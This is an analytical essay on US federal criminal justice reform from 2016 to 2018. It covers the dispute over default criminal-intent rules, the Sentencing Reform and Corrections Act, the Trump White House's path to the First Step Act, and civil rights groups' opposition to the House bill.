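Leslie Caldwell, who ran the Justice Department's Criminal Division, presented the Obama administration's objections before the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Statement of Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell* (2016), she warned that defendants could escape by claiming ignorance of the law, and that courts would spend years deciding which statutes the new rule covered. She also cited recent food safety cases. A distributor's dirty cantaloupes had caused at least 33 deaths and hospitalized 147 people, and investigators had linked an egg producer to about 2,000 reported illnesses. Caldwell supported the SRCA and hoped the argument about intent wouldn't stop it.

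The Senate Judiciary Committee transcript *The Adequacy of Criminal Intent Standards in Federal Prosecutions* (2016) shows that the committee's Republican chairman, Chuck Grassley, was among the harshest critics of the criminal intent bill. He said his constituents never complained that it was too easy to jail executives for fraud or for selling poisonous food. He described the bill's supporters as a few think tanks and white-collar defense lawyers, accused them of "holding an unrelated bill hostage", and asked why they couldn't pass their own.

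Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general, said that once Congress passes one reform, apathy sets in and legislators lose interest in the rest. Hatch likewise said that intent reform was very unlikely to pass on its own. So anyone who cared more about intent than about sentences had reason to hold out, or refuse to support a bill until a missing provision was added. This alarmed the sponsors of the SRCA, who could see their bill failing over a question they had deliberately left out.

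Lee, who had sponsored both bills, took a different position. He wanted a default rule but promised to vote for the SRCA without one.

Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat who had helped negotiate the SRCA, worried that the whole sentencing effort had been a "Trojan horse" for intent reform. The history doesn't support that suspicion because, as the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) pointed out, intent had been a central theme of a bipartisan House task force in 2013 and 2014, before anyone had written the SRCA. But Grassley's complaint about hostage-taking was fair, since two of the five sponsors of S. 2298, Cruz and Perdue, opposed the SRCA itself, and Goodlatte had said that any deal without intent rules would not get far in the House.

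Some of the most frightening examples on the other side were also wrong. Caldwell and Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois said that prosecutors might have to prove that the terrorists who attacked Mumbai in 2008 knew that Americans were among their victims. Stephen Saltzburg, a law professor who testified for the American Bar Association against a blanket default, pointed out that the bill exempted elements that only establish federal jurisdiction. The bill's exclusion for conduct dangerous to life or limb would have covered the attack even more plainly. A White House official had made a similar claim about the House bill in November, with better reason, because that bill's default rule had no such exceptions.

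Caldwell's argument was stronger on child sexual exploitation. Courts have consistently held that prosecutors don't have to prove the defendant knew the victim was under 18. Meese assured senators that the bill would not affect these cases, but that is hard to reconcile with its text, which would have stopped courts from inferring strict liability when a statute didn't mention intent.

### Would a default rule protect ordinary people or companies?

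Supporters relied heavily on stories about ordinary people. Meese described the racing driver Bobby Unser, whom the government prosecuted after he got lost in a blizzard and strayed onto restricted federal land on his snowmobile. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, described an engineer at a military retirement home who was convicted after he diverted a sewage backup the way the staff had done for 20 years. Grassley replied that there was more to that case. Hatch recalled defending a dry cleaner with poor English who had made a mistake on his taxes. But by Hatch's account, one of the charges was willful filing of false returns, which already required prosecutors to prove willfulness, and the man won.

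Saltzburg gave a better example. If he drove a melon to his mother in Philadelphia on a hot day and it spoiled on the way, he would technically have put adulterated food into interstate commerce. No prosecutor would charge him, but he didn't think people should have to rely on prosecutors' restraint.

These injustices are real, but they account for very few federal prisoners. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, people convicted of regulatory crimes made up 0.08 percent of the federal prison population, or roughly 160 people. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, testified that the government prosecuted about 2,100 regulatory crimes a year and brought only about 250 corporate cases. Democrats kept asking supporters for a list of the statutes that trapped innocent people. Hatch reasonably answered that nobody could supply one, because even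 the government had no complete list of federal crimes. The SRCA's inventory would have supplied the list, but he didn't want to wait for it.

Business groups expected to gain. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's *U.S. Chamber Applauds House Judiciary Committee Passage of Criminal Code Improvement Act* presented the House bill as protection for "everyday Americans", but the institute belongs to the country's main business lobby. Caldwell, who had prosecuted the Enron case, explained why executives would benefit. Prosecutors can usually convict the trader who made the illegal trade or the accountant who altered the books. It is much harder to show what executives knew about the conduct, and harder still to show that they knew it was illegal.

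Still, the change had supporters on both the left and the right. The NACDL, whose members defend poor clients as well as rich ones, campaigned for it. The association's letter to the House committee, *The Criminal Code Improvement Act of 2015*, listed two prominent Democrats, Conyers and Sheila Jackson Lee of Texas, among the bill's sponsors. The association told senators that the change would not benefit only white-collar defendants.

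Caldwell's evidence partly supports the defense lawyers. Her list of prosecutions at risk included corporate fraud, illegal re-entry by deported immigrants, and the use of guns in drug crimes, and most people charged with the last two are not executives. When Whitehouse invited her to agree that the bill would mostly affect regulatory offenses, she declined. So the bill's opponents were arguing both that it would help only the powerful and that it would help almost everyone accused of a federal crime, and those claims are hard to reconcile.

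In *Mens Rea Reform and its Discontents* (2019), Benjamin Levin, whose work on the "over" and "mass" frames came up earlier, uses the dispute to criticize the reformers who opposed the bills. He objects to the thinking behind their opposition and takes no side on any particular proposal. He argues that critics of mass incarceration still treated criminal law as the natural answer to a social problem, and that they made exceptions to their own principles for defendants they disliked. In his view, when they saw that rich defendants were treated better than poor ones, they wanted to treat the rich more harshly rather than treat the poor better. *Decarceration and Default Mental States* (Levin 2021) goes further and argues that people worried about mass incarceration should find intent reform appealing. In *On Guilty Minds*, Serota makes the related claim that his own version of reform would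 benefit poor people and people of color most.

Levin's criticism applies well to Robinson, who objected partly because too few white-collar offenders went to prison. A civil liberties lawyer wouldn't usually accept that as a reason to deny someone a defense. It applies less well to the Leadership Conference, whose main concern was the people who would drink the water. Weissman also had a reason unrelated to resentment for treating companies differently. They weigh costs and benefits, so the threat of prosecution is more likely to change what they do. Meese answered that civil fines would remain available and that prison should be for people who are morally to blame. The strength of his answer depends on whether fines alone would make managers check their washing equipment, and nobody at the hearing offered evidence on that.

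A narrower rule could have met much of the concern on both sides. Saltzburg explained that the American Bar Association opposed imprisoning anyone for a crime with no mental element, but did not extend that principle to organizations. If Congress had required proof that individuals knew the facts before they could be imprisoned, it would have protected Unser and the man with the melon without giving companies a new defense. S. 2298 went well beyond that by covering corporations, generally requiring knowledge of the law, and applying to existing statutes and even to much past conduct.

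The distinction between people and companies also helps in judging Koch's motives. Whitehouse, who named Koch Industries among the frequent offenders he had in mind, said he would be persuaded of the supporters' good faith if they kept criminal intent separate from sentencing reform and exempted organizations. Holden had in effect already agreed to the separation, but Hatch rejected the exemption, saying that the law should protect everyone, however rich or poor. It was therefore reasonable to suspect self-interest. A wish to make companies harder to prosecute would explain why the bills were so broad, but not why Koch was willing to let sentencing reform pass without them.

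Other compromises were possible. Grassley thought a default rule for future crimes might be worth discussing, and John Cornyn of Texas, the second-ranking Senate Republican, proposed something similar. Caldwell opposed even that, because Congress constantly amends old statutes and courts would have to decide whether an amended crime counted as new. Hatch said he was open to changes but wanted to pass the default first and fix any problems afterward, while the Justice Department wanted to address intent statute by statute.

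### How much did the dispute hurt the SRCA?

The SRCA died in 2016 without a Senate floor vote. Most of the evidence points to causes other than the dispute over criminal intent.

In February 2016, The Marshall Project's *Justice Reform, RIP?* (2016) called an intent amendment a "potential poison pill", meaning an addition that would make the bill's own supporters abandon it. The amendment was one of many threats it listed, including election-year fear of looking soft on crime, the heroin epidemic and Republican reluctance to give President Obama a victory. In September, when the bill had clearly failed, The Marshall Project's *Criminal Justice Reform* (2016) reviewed the reasons and did not mention intent.

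The New York Times' *Why the Senate Couldn’t Pass a Crime Bill Both Parties Backed* (2016) mentioned the dispute over intent only among "other factors". Its main explanation came from Cornyn, a supporter of the bill, who said Majority Leader Mitch McConnell had not wanted to bring up an issue that split Senate Republicans so close to an election. Most people expected the bill to pass easily if McConnell allowed a vote, which suggests that disagreement about intent had not cost it a majority.

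The Republicans who fought hardest against the SRCA objected to shorter sentences. Tom Cotton of Arkansas said the country suffered from "under-incarceration". In May 2016, according to The Washington Times (2016), he argued that Congress could not make sentences less severe and less certain without increasing crime. A default mens rea rule would not have addressed that objection. The sponsors rewrote parts of the sentencing package to win over more Republicans, but McConnell still would not change his position, HuffPost reported.

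Later events support the same conclusion. The sponsors reintroduced the SRCA in October 2017, again without a default rule. The Judiciary Committee approved it 16-5 in February 2018, but it stalled again. Salon's *Biggest obstacles to prison reform?* (2018) blamed McConnell and Donald Trump in its headline.

The dispute could still have killed the bill later. If the Senate had passed the SRCA, the two chambers would have had to agree on a text, and Goodlatte was demanding intent rules that many Democrats rejected. Cornyn warned that Congress would have to settle the question at some point, whatever the Senate did. The fight also took up part of a short legislative year and made allies suspicious of each other. It was a serious obstacle, but McConnell stopped the bill before the chambers had to negotiate. H.R. 4002 also failed. Congress's bill summary shows that the committee formally reported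 it to the House on December 23, 2016, less than two weeks before that Congress ended.

The coalition had another weakness, largely unrelated to criminal intent. The Marshall Project noted that Koch Industries was one of the largest contributors to Cotton's campaigns, presumably for business reasons. Holden could honestly promise not to block sentencing reform while his company helped fund the senator who was trying hardest to block it. Progressive partners looking for bad faith in the intent dispute might have learned more from the company's donations.

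### What Koch gave up in 2018, and what came later

Hatch and the same four colleagues introduced a new Mens Rea Reform Act in October 2017. A year later, all five voted for the First Step Act, which contains no default rule.

The omission goes back to the House bill, which dealt only with prisons. When senators widened the bill in November 2018, they borrowed from the SRCA, whose sponsors had always kept intent separate. Grassley still chaired the committee, and the bill needed Democratic votes to reach 60. Democrats who had called the default rule a gift to polluters in 2016 were unlikely to accept it two years later. Adding the rule would have risked the whole bill for a provision Koch had already said it could do without.

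The act contains neither the default rule Koch wanted nor the inventory of crimes, which even Caldwell and the Leadership Conference had supported. The Koch network also got no promise that Congress would return to the subject, but it lobbied for the bill to the end. TIME reported that the network and the ACLU both ran ads for the late-2018 version, and that the ACLU's ads named McConnell as a roadblock. By supporting the bill, Koch gave up the bargaining power that Meese had warned conservatives not to waste. Meese's prediction has held up fairly well, because Congress had still not enacted a default rule when the issue returned to the White House in 2025.

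On May 9, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14294, "Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations", which covers crimes that consist of breaking an agency's regulations. Under the order, the government disfavors criminal enforcement of these offenses and generally reserves it for people who know what the rules require and choose to break them. For strict liability offenses, agencies should consider civil penalties first. Each agency had a year to list its criminal regulations and the state of mind each one requires. Agencies also had to examine whether they could legally adopt a default state-of-mind standard.

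This gives conservatives part of what they had wanted in 2015, without progressive votes. But a president can't add an element to a crime that Congress has defined. The order guides officials in deciding whom to refer and prosecute, gives defendants no right they can enforce in court, and lasts only until a president revokes it. The melon packer would still be guilty under the same statute, though less likely to face charges. The order also exempts immigration enforcement, so it doesn't help one of the largest groups of poor defendants in the federal courts.

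A permanent change still needs legislation. Representative Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, introduced another Mens Rea Reform Act in January 2025. Two months later, Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, introduced the Count the Crimes to Cut Act. It would have the attorney general list federal crimes and the state of mind each requires, much like the inventory Grassley and Durbin offered in 2015.

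## How did the Trump White House come to back the bill?

The SRCA died the same autumn Donald Trump won the presidency. Trump had called himself the "law and order candidate" and repeatedly talked about bringing back stop-and-frisk policing. Van Jones and Jessica Jackson of #cut50 recalled in a CNN commentary that private prison shares jumped the day after the election. Trump then chose Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama, who had helped stop the SRCA, as attorney general. Jackson told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that she "thought everything was over," and according to Hopwood, most reformers expected to spend four years on defense.

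Two years later, Trump endorsed a bill containing several of the SRCA's sentencing provisions. By May 2018 he had promised to sign a prison reform bill. In August he told senators privately that he liked the idea of adding sentencing reform, and in November he said so publicly. Participants tend to credit the moments they witnessed, so the order of events helps check their accounts.

### Kushner and the choice to start with prisons

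Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and senior adviser, had visited his father in federal prison nearly every weekend, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the surprising surge of hope for US criminal justice reform*. His father, the property developer Charles Kushner, began 14 months in an Alabama prison camp in 2005 for tax evasion, illegal campaign contributions and witness tampering.

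The Marshall Project's *Can Jared Kushner Save Criminal Justice Reform?* (2017) describes how the family prepared by flying to the Washington area to meet Pat Nolan, who had been to prison himself. Nolan explained phone lists, visits and how an Orthodox Jewish prisoner might keep his utensils kosher. In July 2017 Nolan read that Kushner was well placed to help the cause and began sending him memos, which Kushner usually answered within hours. Nolan recalls that when someone at a meeting brought up savings, Kushner cut in to say that they weren't doing this to save money. However, Central Florida Public Media (2017) reported that a White House spokesman mentioned savings to taxpayers that September.

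Kushner led the Office of American Innovation, a White House unit that looked for ideas outside government. Brooke Rollins joined it in early 2018 from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank she had led when Texas passed prison reforms in 2007. The Texas attorney general later told Trump that the state had expected to spend $2 billion on prisons but instead put $241 million into treatment and job help, and went on to close eight prisons. Republicans who feared looking soft on crime could point to that record.

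Kushner wanted sentencing reform as well. In the fall of 2017 he invited members of the Senate Judiciary Committee to dinner at his home, and Senate sources told The Marshall Project that he had pledged White House support for the reintroduced SRCA. At the dinner, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse raised the problem of Sessions.

For the next few months, Kushner dealt with Sessions by avoiding the subject of sentencing. Vice reported that Kushner dropped it from the agenda of a January 2018 meeting with Trump so that Sessions would attend. Sessions came and agreed that federal prisons should do more to prevent reoffending, according to Axios' *Trump and Sessions show interest in prison reform* (2018). Mark Holden of Koch Industries, who attended, said Sessions was "totally on board" with prison reform.

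Sessions would not support anything more. In February he wrote to Chuck Grassley that passing the SRCA would be "a grave error", and Grassley replied on Twitter, "AGs execute laws CONGRESS WRITES THEM!" (CNN, 2018). Grassley suspected that the White House had approved the letter, according to *Republican lawmaker clashes with Sessions over sentencing reform bill* (Lynch, 2018). If he was right, part of the White House had approved an attack on a bill that Kushner had reportedly promised to support.

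On February 27, White House officials told reporters that sentencing reform had no path forward and that "smaller bits" had a better chance, according to The Hill's *White House deals blow to Grassley’s criminal justice bill*. They backed a prison bill by Representative Doug Collins instead. Axios' *White House makes first legislative move on prison reform* (2018) explained that Kushner agreed to start with prison reform because of Sessions' and Trump's positions. The Creators column *For Trump Son-in-Law Jared Kushner, Prison Reform Is Personal* described the arrangement as a trade in which reformers would delay their sentencing push and Sessions would not block prison reform.

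### Sessions fights the smaller bill too

If Sessions ever agreed to such a trade, he didn't keep to it. While the House bill was being drafted, his department tried to insert provisions that the bill's supporters called "poison pills", including a new mandatory minimum. Democrats working with Kushner began to ask whether the bill was worth the political risk. Jackson told CNN (2018) that Kushner took the reformers' side and promised not to let the department do it again. In his 2022 memoir, Kushner says that last-minute changes from the department stopped a committee session on the bill in April.

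In the dispute's most quoted line, also from the memoir, Sessions told Kushner, "If the boy does the crime, you've got to lock him up", according to Diamond's *Kushner recounts Jeff Sessions' attempts to block Trump's landmark criminal justice reform*. Kushner is the only source for the wording, but the Justice Department's own correspondence confirms its hostility to the bill. On July 12 the department warned the White House that the House bill would erode "truth-in-sentencing principles" and create "impossible administrative burdens", according to Washington Free Beacon's *In Letter to Trump, DOJ Blasts FIRST STEP Act*. Truth-in-sentencing laws make prisoners serve a set share of their term, most often 85 percent. FreedomWorks replied in *DOJ Overtly Attempts to Undermine President Trump's Prison Reform Agenda* that prisoners who move to halfway houses remain in custody.

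Kushner had set aside the changes to sentencing laws that many Democrats wanted most, yet Sessions still did not consent, and the Justice Department was attacking the bill. But the smaller bill passed the House, which gave the Senate a bill it could add to.

The fight also led the director of the Bureau of Prisons, Mark Inch, to resign in May after less than a year. He felt that Kushner had marginalized him in talks on the bill, according to three officials cited in a New York Times report that CNN (2018) summarized.

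Sessions was in a weak position to oppose the bill because Trump was furious with him for recusing himself from the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Around the time of the White House summit in May, Sessions brought a memorandum against the bill to a meeting with Trump, Kushner and Energy Secretary Rick Perry. Two unnamed sources told CNN that Trump shut him down before he got far. The claim that Trump "liked the idea of overruling Sessions" comes from only one unnamed person, but Trump's public attacks on Sessions make it easy to believe.

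### The summit and Alice Johnson

On May 18, 2018, Kushner gathered reformers from the left and right in the East Room of the White House. Jones hosted a panel on which Kushner talked about his father's imprisonment, Good Morning America reported, and he also appeared with Perry and Rollins. Topeka Sam of #cut50, who had served time in federal prison, asked for free sanitary products for women in prison. Jones and Jackson say provisions on women's needs went into the bill within days.

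Trump thanked Jones and Kushner and promised to sign a bill. "If you see something you don't like, call me," he told Jones, according to the White House transcript. He also described a friend who had hired three former prisoners, two of whom turned out to be "superstars". Holden, who was sitting in the front row near Sessions, took this unscripted story as a sign that Trump meant what he said. But Trump praised only job training, drug treatment, mental health care and second chances after release, and did not mention shorter sentences.

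Kim Kardashian West, the reality television star, brought Trump a case about the length of a prison sentence. She had seen a video about Alice Marie Johnson, a first-time offender from Memphis who was serving life without parole for her part in a cocaine trafficking operation. According to TooFab's (2022) report on Kushner's memoir, Kardashian West contacted Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, in 2017, and Ivanka passed the case to Kushner, her husband. Time's *How Unlikely Allies Got Prison Reform Done* reports that skeptical officials canceled a first meeting at the last minute and asked for a thousand letters of support. Kardashian West met Trump in the Oval Office on May 30, 2018. A week later he commuted Johnson's sentence, and she went home at 63 after more than 21 years in prison.

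White House officials told Time that this meeting was the turning point. Trump had promised to sign a prison bill 12 days earlier, so the meeting can't explain his support for prison reform, but it could explain why he grew more comfortable with sentencing reform. Johnson was serving life without parole, which better classes or a prison nearer home would not have changed. Her release also won Trump wide praise. When he endorsed the bill in November, he used her as his example just after mentioning its sentencing provisions, although he said she had about 25 years left to serve.

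### Trump's fear of another Willie Horton

Trump worried that someone freed under the bill would commit a crime like Willie Horton's and ruin him in the 2020 election. Horton, a convicted murderer in Massachusetts, raped a woman after the state let him out on a weekend furlough. In 1988 Republicans used the case in attack ads against Michael Dukakis, the state's governor and the Democratic candidate for president. Senator Tom Cotton, the bill's chief opponent in Congress, encouraged Trump's fear, and Kushner writes that Sessions did too.

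Kushner responded by bringing in Republican governors. In early August, Trump met several of them and a Democrat, John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey. According to the White House transcript, Phil Bryant of Mississippi, a former undercover narcotics officer, said his state's prison population had fallen by 3,000 and crime by 6 percent since 2014. When Republican legislators there had worried about what to tell voters, he had said, "You tell them to call me." Perry said he had probably signed more execution orders than any governor in history, then told Trump that sentencing reform belonged with prison reform. Advisers told Time that Bryant also urged Trump not to let fear of a Horton-style ad stop him. Holly Harris of the Justice Action Network called the governors' voices "critical" in the Associated Press article *Kushner credited for pushing rare bipartisan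 bill* (2018).

By August 22 Trump had privately told senators and aides that he liked the idea of adding Grassley's sentencing reforms to the House bill. "I don't care about the politics," he said, according to Axios' *Trump to meet with Sessions, Kushner to discuss sentencing reform* (2018). Hopwood gives Grassley most of the credit for this change. The senator had moved Trump's judicial nominees through his committee and was owed favors. Also on August 22, conservative supporters sent Trump a letter (posted by the Institute for Policy Innovation, 2018). They thanked him for getting the bill through the House and called President Obama's earlier effort "half-hearted".

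The next day Trump put the bill off until after the midterm elections. Cotton had reached him and raised Horton again, and Mitch McConnell had told him that the bill divided Republicans. CNN (2018) reported that, according to Sessions's spokesman, the president had agreed not to support reform that would reduce sentences. The Associated Press instead described a delay that would give supporters time to settle details, which is closer to what happened. Even so, Jones thought the bill was dead. *Trump Backs Out on FIRST STEP*, in the Washington Free Beacon, cited one unnamed source who said that Kushner and Rollins were the only people at a high-level meeting that week who had no concerns about the bill.

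On September 5, Kushner brought Jones and Kardashian West to the Oval Office for a half-hour meeting with Trump. Jones said Trump "was afraid," and both say that whenever he mentioned Horton, they reminded him of Alice Johnson. Their accounts match, but both supported the bill and were describing their own success, and the fullest report comes from CNN, where Jones was a host. The meeting can't have settled the matter, because Trump waited another ten weeks before endorsing anything.

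### What made the endorsement safe

Kushner and his allies spent much of that time winning over people who might otherwise have attacked Trump from the right. To gain the support of police and prosecutors' groups, they agreed to bar people with certain fentanyl convictions from the early-transfer credits. Matt Schlapp, the chairman of the American Conservative Union, says he helped Trump see that conservatives were more open to reform than Trump had assumed. Kushner also telephoned conservative commentators. Senator Dick Durbin told the Los Angeles Times that Kushner once said of an outspoken right-wing critic, "I straightened him out". Durbin would not name the critic, so the story can't be checked, but Sean Hannity of Fox News came out for the bill.

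Trump forced Sessions to resign just after the midterms. Experts and advocates told The Christian Science Monitor that this helped the bill, and it removed the bill's main opponent in the administration. But Trump had warmed to sentencing reform while Sessions was still in office, so the resignation probably affected the timing of Trump's endorsement more than his opinion. Within days of the resignation, the Fraternal Order of Police and the International Association of Chiefs of Police had endorsed the bill.

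On November 14 Trump announced his support in the Roosevelt Room. In his *Remarks on Criminal Justice Reform Legislation* (2018), he said that seven major police organizations backed the bill and that "we could not have gotten here without" law enforcement. He cited Texas, Georgia, Mississippi and Kentucky as tough states that had done something similar. He thanked more than 2,000 religious leaders, and Kushner twice, but did not mention Jones, Kardashian West or any civil liberties group. The list is weak evidence of what persuaded him, because presidents choose whom to thank in public with voters in mind, but it is better evidence of what he needed before he would go public. He had liked the compromise since August, and by November he also had police support and the election was over.

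Kushner's importance is the best-supported part of this account, because people who disagreed with him on nearly everything else attested to it. Cory Booker, a Democratic senator, told the Associated Press, "I don't think this would have happened without him." Hopwood heard members of both parties call Kushner the most important person in getting the bill passed, apart from the politicians who voted for it. Jones and Jackson give most of the credit to former prisoners and their families, who spent months telling their stories at the White House and in Congress, but they count Kushner among those families. They also say advisers had told Trump the issue was popular in swing states.

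### What progressive partners paid for access

The political consequences of working with Kushner varied widely among progressives. Hakeem Jeffries, the House bill's Democratic sponsor, didn't want to be seen at the White House. When Kushner invited him to the West Wing in the spring of 2018, Jeffries and Cedric Richmond, the chairman of the Congressional Black Caucus, refused, and Kushner came to Capitol Hill for breakfast instead. The relationship has lasted, and PBS reported in 2026 that Kushner had met with Jeffries, by then the House Democratic leader, whom Trump had met only once since returning to office.

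Jones faced far more criticism. He said that walking into the Trump White House for the summit felt like "political suicide", and people on social media called him and other participants "Uncle Toms". He also praised Trump publicly, tweeting after the endorsement that Trump was "on his way to becoming the uniter-in-Chief" on criminal justice. When he interviewed Kushner at a CNN event a few weeks later, critics accused him of asking soft questions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The First Step Act is a rare win in the Trump era*. Kushner was then being criticized for his friendship with the Saudi crown prince after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Asked about this on Democracy Now!'s *Congress Touts First Step Act as Criminal Justice Victory*, Jones declined to go through the administration's record, saying, "I've got 99 conflicts with the Trump administration, but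 prisons ain't one."

The Movement for Black Lives, a coalition of more than 150 Black-led organizations, called the bill "custom-made for rich white men". The group objected that the exclusions kept most Black prisoners from benefiting, and that the bill gave "liberal cover" to an administration that was caging Black, brown and working-class people. Alicia Garza, a co-founder of Black Lives Matter, said Trump had taken up the issue "so that he can free his friends".

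Jones had an easy answer to Garza's charge, which was that Trump could have pardoned his friends. He also pointed out that most Black members of Congress had voted for the bill, and he said it made no sentence longer. That last claim was nearly true, but the act can lengthen drug traffickers' sentences by newly counting violent felonies against them. Jackson cited a U.S. Sentencing Commission analysis that, she said, found the exclusions fell about evenly on white, Black and Hispanic prisoners. She expected the crack provision to release more African Americans than people of any other race.

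These replies don't fully answer the complaint about liberal cover, which was about what Trump would gain from the alliance. Jones and Jackson had themselves written that his advisers thought it could win him votes. Jones answered that Democrats would gain too, because Republicans who had embraced the bill would struggle to call their opponents soft on crime in 2020. Jackson made a more urgent point, that former prisoners had refused to tell people still in prison to wait another four years. Sam said of the White House that "it's our house", whoever was living there.

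The ACLU worked with Kushner on less friendly terms. By December 2018 it had filed 107 lawsuits against the Trump administration. Its director, Anthony Romero, told Kushner at a summer meeting that an earlier version of the bill was "anemic", and Kushner kept calling and texting him on weekends. By Kushner's account, Kamala Harris, then a senator, refused to meet him, but she still voted for the bill. So Jones could probably have worked with the White House without praising the president so warmly. But the ACLU opposed the House bill that spring, and Kushner was working with #cut50 when the Justice Department tried to slip a new mandatory minimum sentence into the draft.

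## Why did civil rights groups oppose the House bill, and did holding out work?

Many groups besides the ACLU opposed the House bill. On May 8, 2018, as the House Judiciary Committee prepared to vote, the Leadership Conference and 74 other organizations sent committee members a letter titled *Vote “No” on The FIRST STEP Act* (2018). The committee approved the bill 25-5 that week, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, *Jeffries Bipartisan Prison Reform Bill Advances in the House of Representatives* (2018). On May 21, the day before the floor vote, the Leadership Conference wrote to every representative, this time with 108 other organizations. The AFL-CIO and the racial justice group Color of Change signed only the first letter.

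The signatories ranged from the NAACP and the Service Employees International Union to the tenants' association of 334 East 92nd Street, so their number is only a rough guide to their strength. The Leadership Conference and the ACLU applied more direct pressure by promising to count the vote on the scorecards they use to rate legislators. Supporters also had a joint letter, which 37 organizations had signed by May 30. ALEC Action, the advocacy arm of the American Legislative Exchange Council, posted it that day as *Coalition Supports the FIRST STEP Act of 2017* (2018).

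### The case against the House bill

Opponents mainly objected that the bill left sentencing laws unchanged. The Sentencing Project (2018) explained that this could undo the bill's aims, because mandatory minimums for drug offenses keep prisons crowded, and crowding takes money away from the programs meant to prevent reoffending. The Leadership Conference added that the states that had reduced both crime and imprisonment had changed their sentencing laws as well as their prisons.

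The groups also doubted that prisoners could use the new time credits. Under the House bill, credits only moved people sooner to a halfway house or home confinement. But the Bureau of Prisons had been cutting its halfway house contracts, and it rarely used home confinement. The ACLU (2018) cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that a similar bill in 2016 would not affect costs, because prisoners would have no halfway house beds to move to. The Leadership Conference preferred the Bureau's residential drug program, which takes a year off the sentence itself, but 5,000 people were waiting for a place. The House bill authorized $50 million a year for programs, but Congress might never appropriate the money.

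The Leadership Conference counted 48 kinds of conviction that would bar a prisoner from earning credits. The bill also barred anyone deportable, which the ACLU said would cover most undocumented immigrants and many longtime legal residents. The groups objected partly on public safety grounds, because most of the excluded prisoners would one day be released and the bill gave them less reason to take part in programs first. The Leadership Conference noted that drug and immigration offenses accounted for 53.3 percent of federal prisoners. That figure is an upper limit on the share excluded for those offenses, because the bill excluded only some drug offenses, such as trafficking that caused a death or serious injury.

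The risk assessment tool drew the most technical criticism. The bill gave the attorney general 180 days to develop it, and only prisoners with minimum or low scores could use their credits. States generally award such credits for good conduct and use risk scores to decide which programs a person needs. Tying the credits to the score would give the strongest incentive to the people least likely to reoffend. The scores also depend on facts prisoners can't change, such as criminal history, and people from heavily policed Black neighborhoods tend to have longer records. The Leadership Conference cited research on tools in Florida, which it said were twice as likely to be wrong about Black people as about white people.

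Some of its other statistics were weaker. In the Leadership Conference's first letter, the groups complained that 58 percent of people rated high-risk by a federal probation tool were not rearrested. But 42 percent were, and the rating could still be useful if a much smaller share of low-scoring people were rearrested. The groups did not give that figure.

Hopwood, who supported the bill, defended the tool in *Those in Federal Prison and Their Families Can’t-Wait*, a July 2018 post on Michael Santos's website. He compared it with the existing system, in which prison officers could make someone lose good-time credit by writing a disciplinary report. He preferred an algorithm because researchers can check it for racial bias and correct it. The bill also required an audit by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing agency.

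Attorney General Jeff Sessions would be in charge of building the tool, and the opponents did not trust him with it. The Leadership Conference counted 20 mentions of the attorney general in the bill. Hopwood shared their discomfort but said he would have felt much the same about President Obama's Justice Department. He thought federal prisons had become noticeably worse under it.

Finally, the opponents feared that passing a weak bill would keep Congress from passing a strong one. The SRCA's sponsors were still pushing for a Senate vote. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, warned in its *Letter to Congress on the FIRST STEP Act* (Chettiar and Grawert, 2018) that advancing the House bill alone would "derail the best chance in years for real criminal justice reform". It asked the committees to keep improving the bill and to advance it only alongside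 sentencing reform. Edwin Meese had made a similar argument about criminal intent in 2016.

### Democrats and former prisoners on both sides

On May 17, Senators Dick Durbin, Cory Booker and Kamala Harris and Representatives Sheila Jackson Lee and John Lewis, a leader of the 1960s civil rights movement, urged their Democratic colleagues to oppose the bill. The Hill's *Democrats urge colleagues to oppose prison reform bill* quotes their warning that it would be "a step backwards". Reason's *Prison Reform Bill Passes The House; Is Prison Reform Dead?* quotes their argument that its central plan "could actually worsen the situation in our federal prisons". They were willing to accept prison reform if it came with sentencing reform.

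Hakeem Jeffries, the bill's Democratic sponsor, answered the next day with a seven-page letter. According to The Hill's *Dem lawmaker spars with own party over prison reform*, he called theirs "riddled with factual inaccuracies". He denied that the bill kept anyone out of prison programs. He was right that the text excluded people only from the credits, but he did not address the lost incentive. He made a stronger argument about politics, asking how an "all or nothing approach" would get a broader bill past Republicans, who held the presidency and both chambers.

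#cut50, FAMM and the Equal Justice Initiative, a civil rights law group, supported the House bill alongside Koch Industries. Jessica Jackson of #cut50 told Reason that the groups holding out for sentencing reform had "helped us to make this bill as good as it can be", but were now splitting the Democratic vote. The record partly supports her claim that they improved the bill. On May 8 the Leadership Conference had complained that the correction to good-time credit was not retroactive, and the committee made it retroactive that week.

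Former prisoners also disagreed about the bill. WitnessLA reported that about 40 of them wrote to Senate leaders to support it, calling it modest but worthwhile. But the National Council for Incarcerated and Formerly Incarcerated Women and Girls signed both of the Leadership Conference's letters, and JustLeadershipUSA, which trains former prisoners as advocates, signed the first. Some of JustLeadershipUSA's trainees backed the bill. Hopwood says other advocates called supporters sellouts for going to the White House.

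That summer JustLeadershipUSA compared the bill to the 1994 crime bill, which had helped fill federal prisons, and argued that home confinement was another form of incarceration. Hopwood found this baffling. He said thousands of prisoners' families had contacted him, and almost all wanted their relatives at home. People who write to a well-known supporter of a bill are not a random sample, but their views are still some evidence. He said the exceptions were mostly the families of people serving life or very long sentences. The House bill would not have brought those prisoners home, and they had the most to gain from retroactive sentencing reform.

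The House debated the bill on May 22 under a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds majority to pass. The Congressional Record (2018) shows Jerrold Nadler of New York, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, leading the opposition. He said the administration changed its legislative positions almost daily, so its resistance to sentencing reform was no reason to give up on that reform. Danny Davis of Illinois said he would vote no partly because groups he had worked with for years opposed the bill. Eric Holder, Obama's former attorney general, had criticized the bill in that day's Washington Post, and Doug Collins, the bill's Republican sponsor, asked why Holder had not acted while in office.

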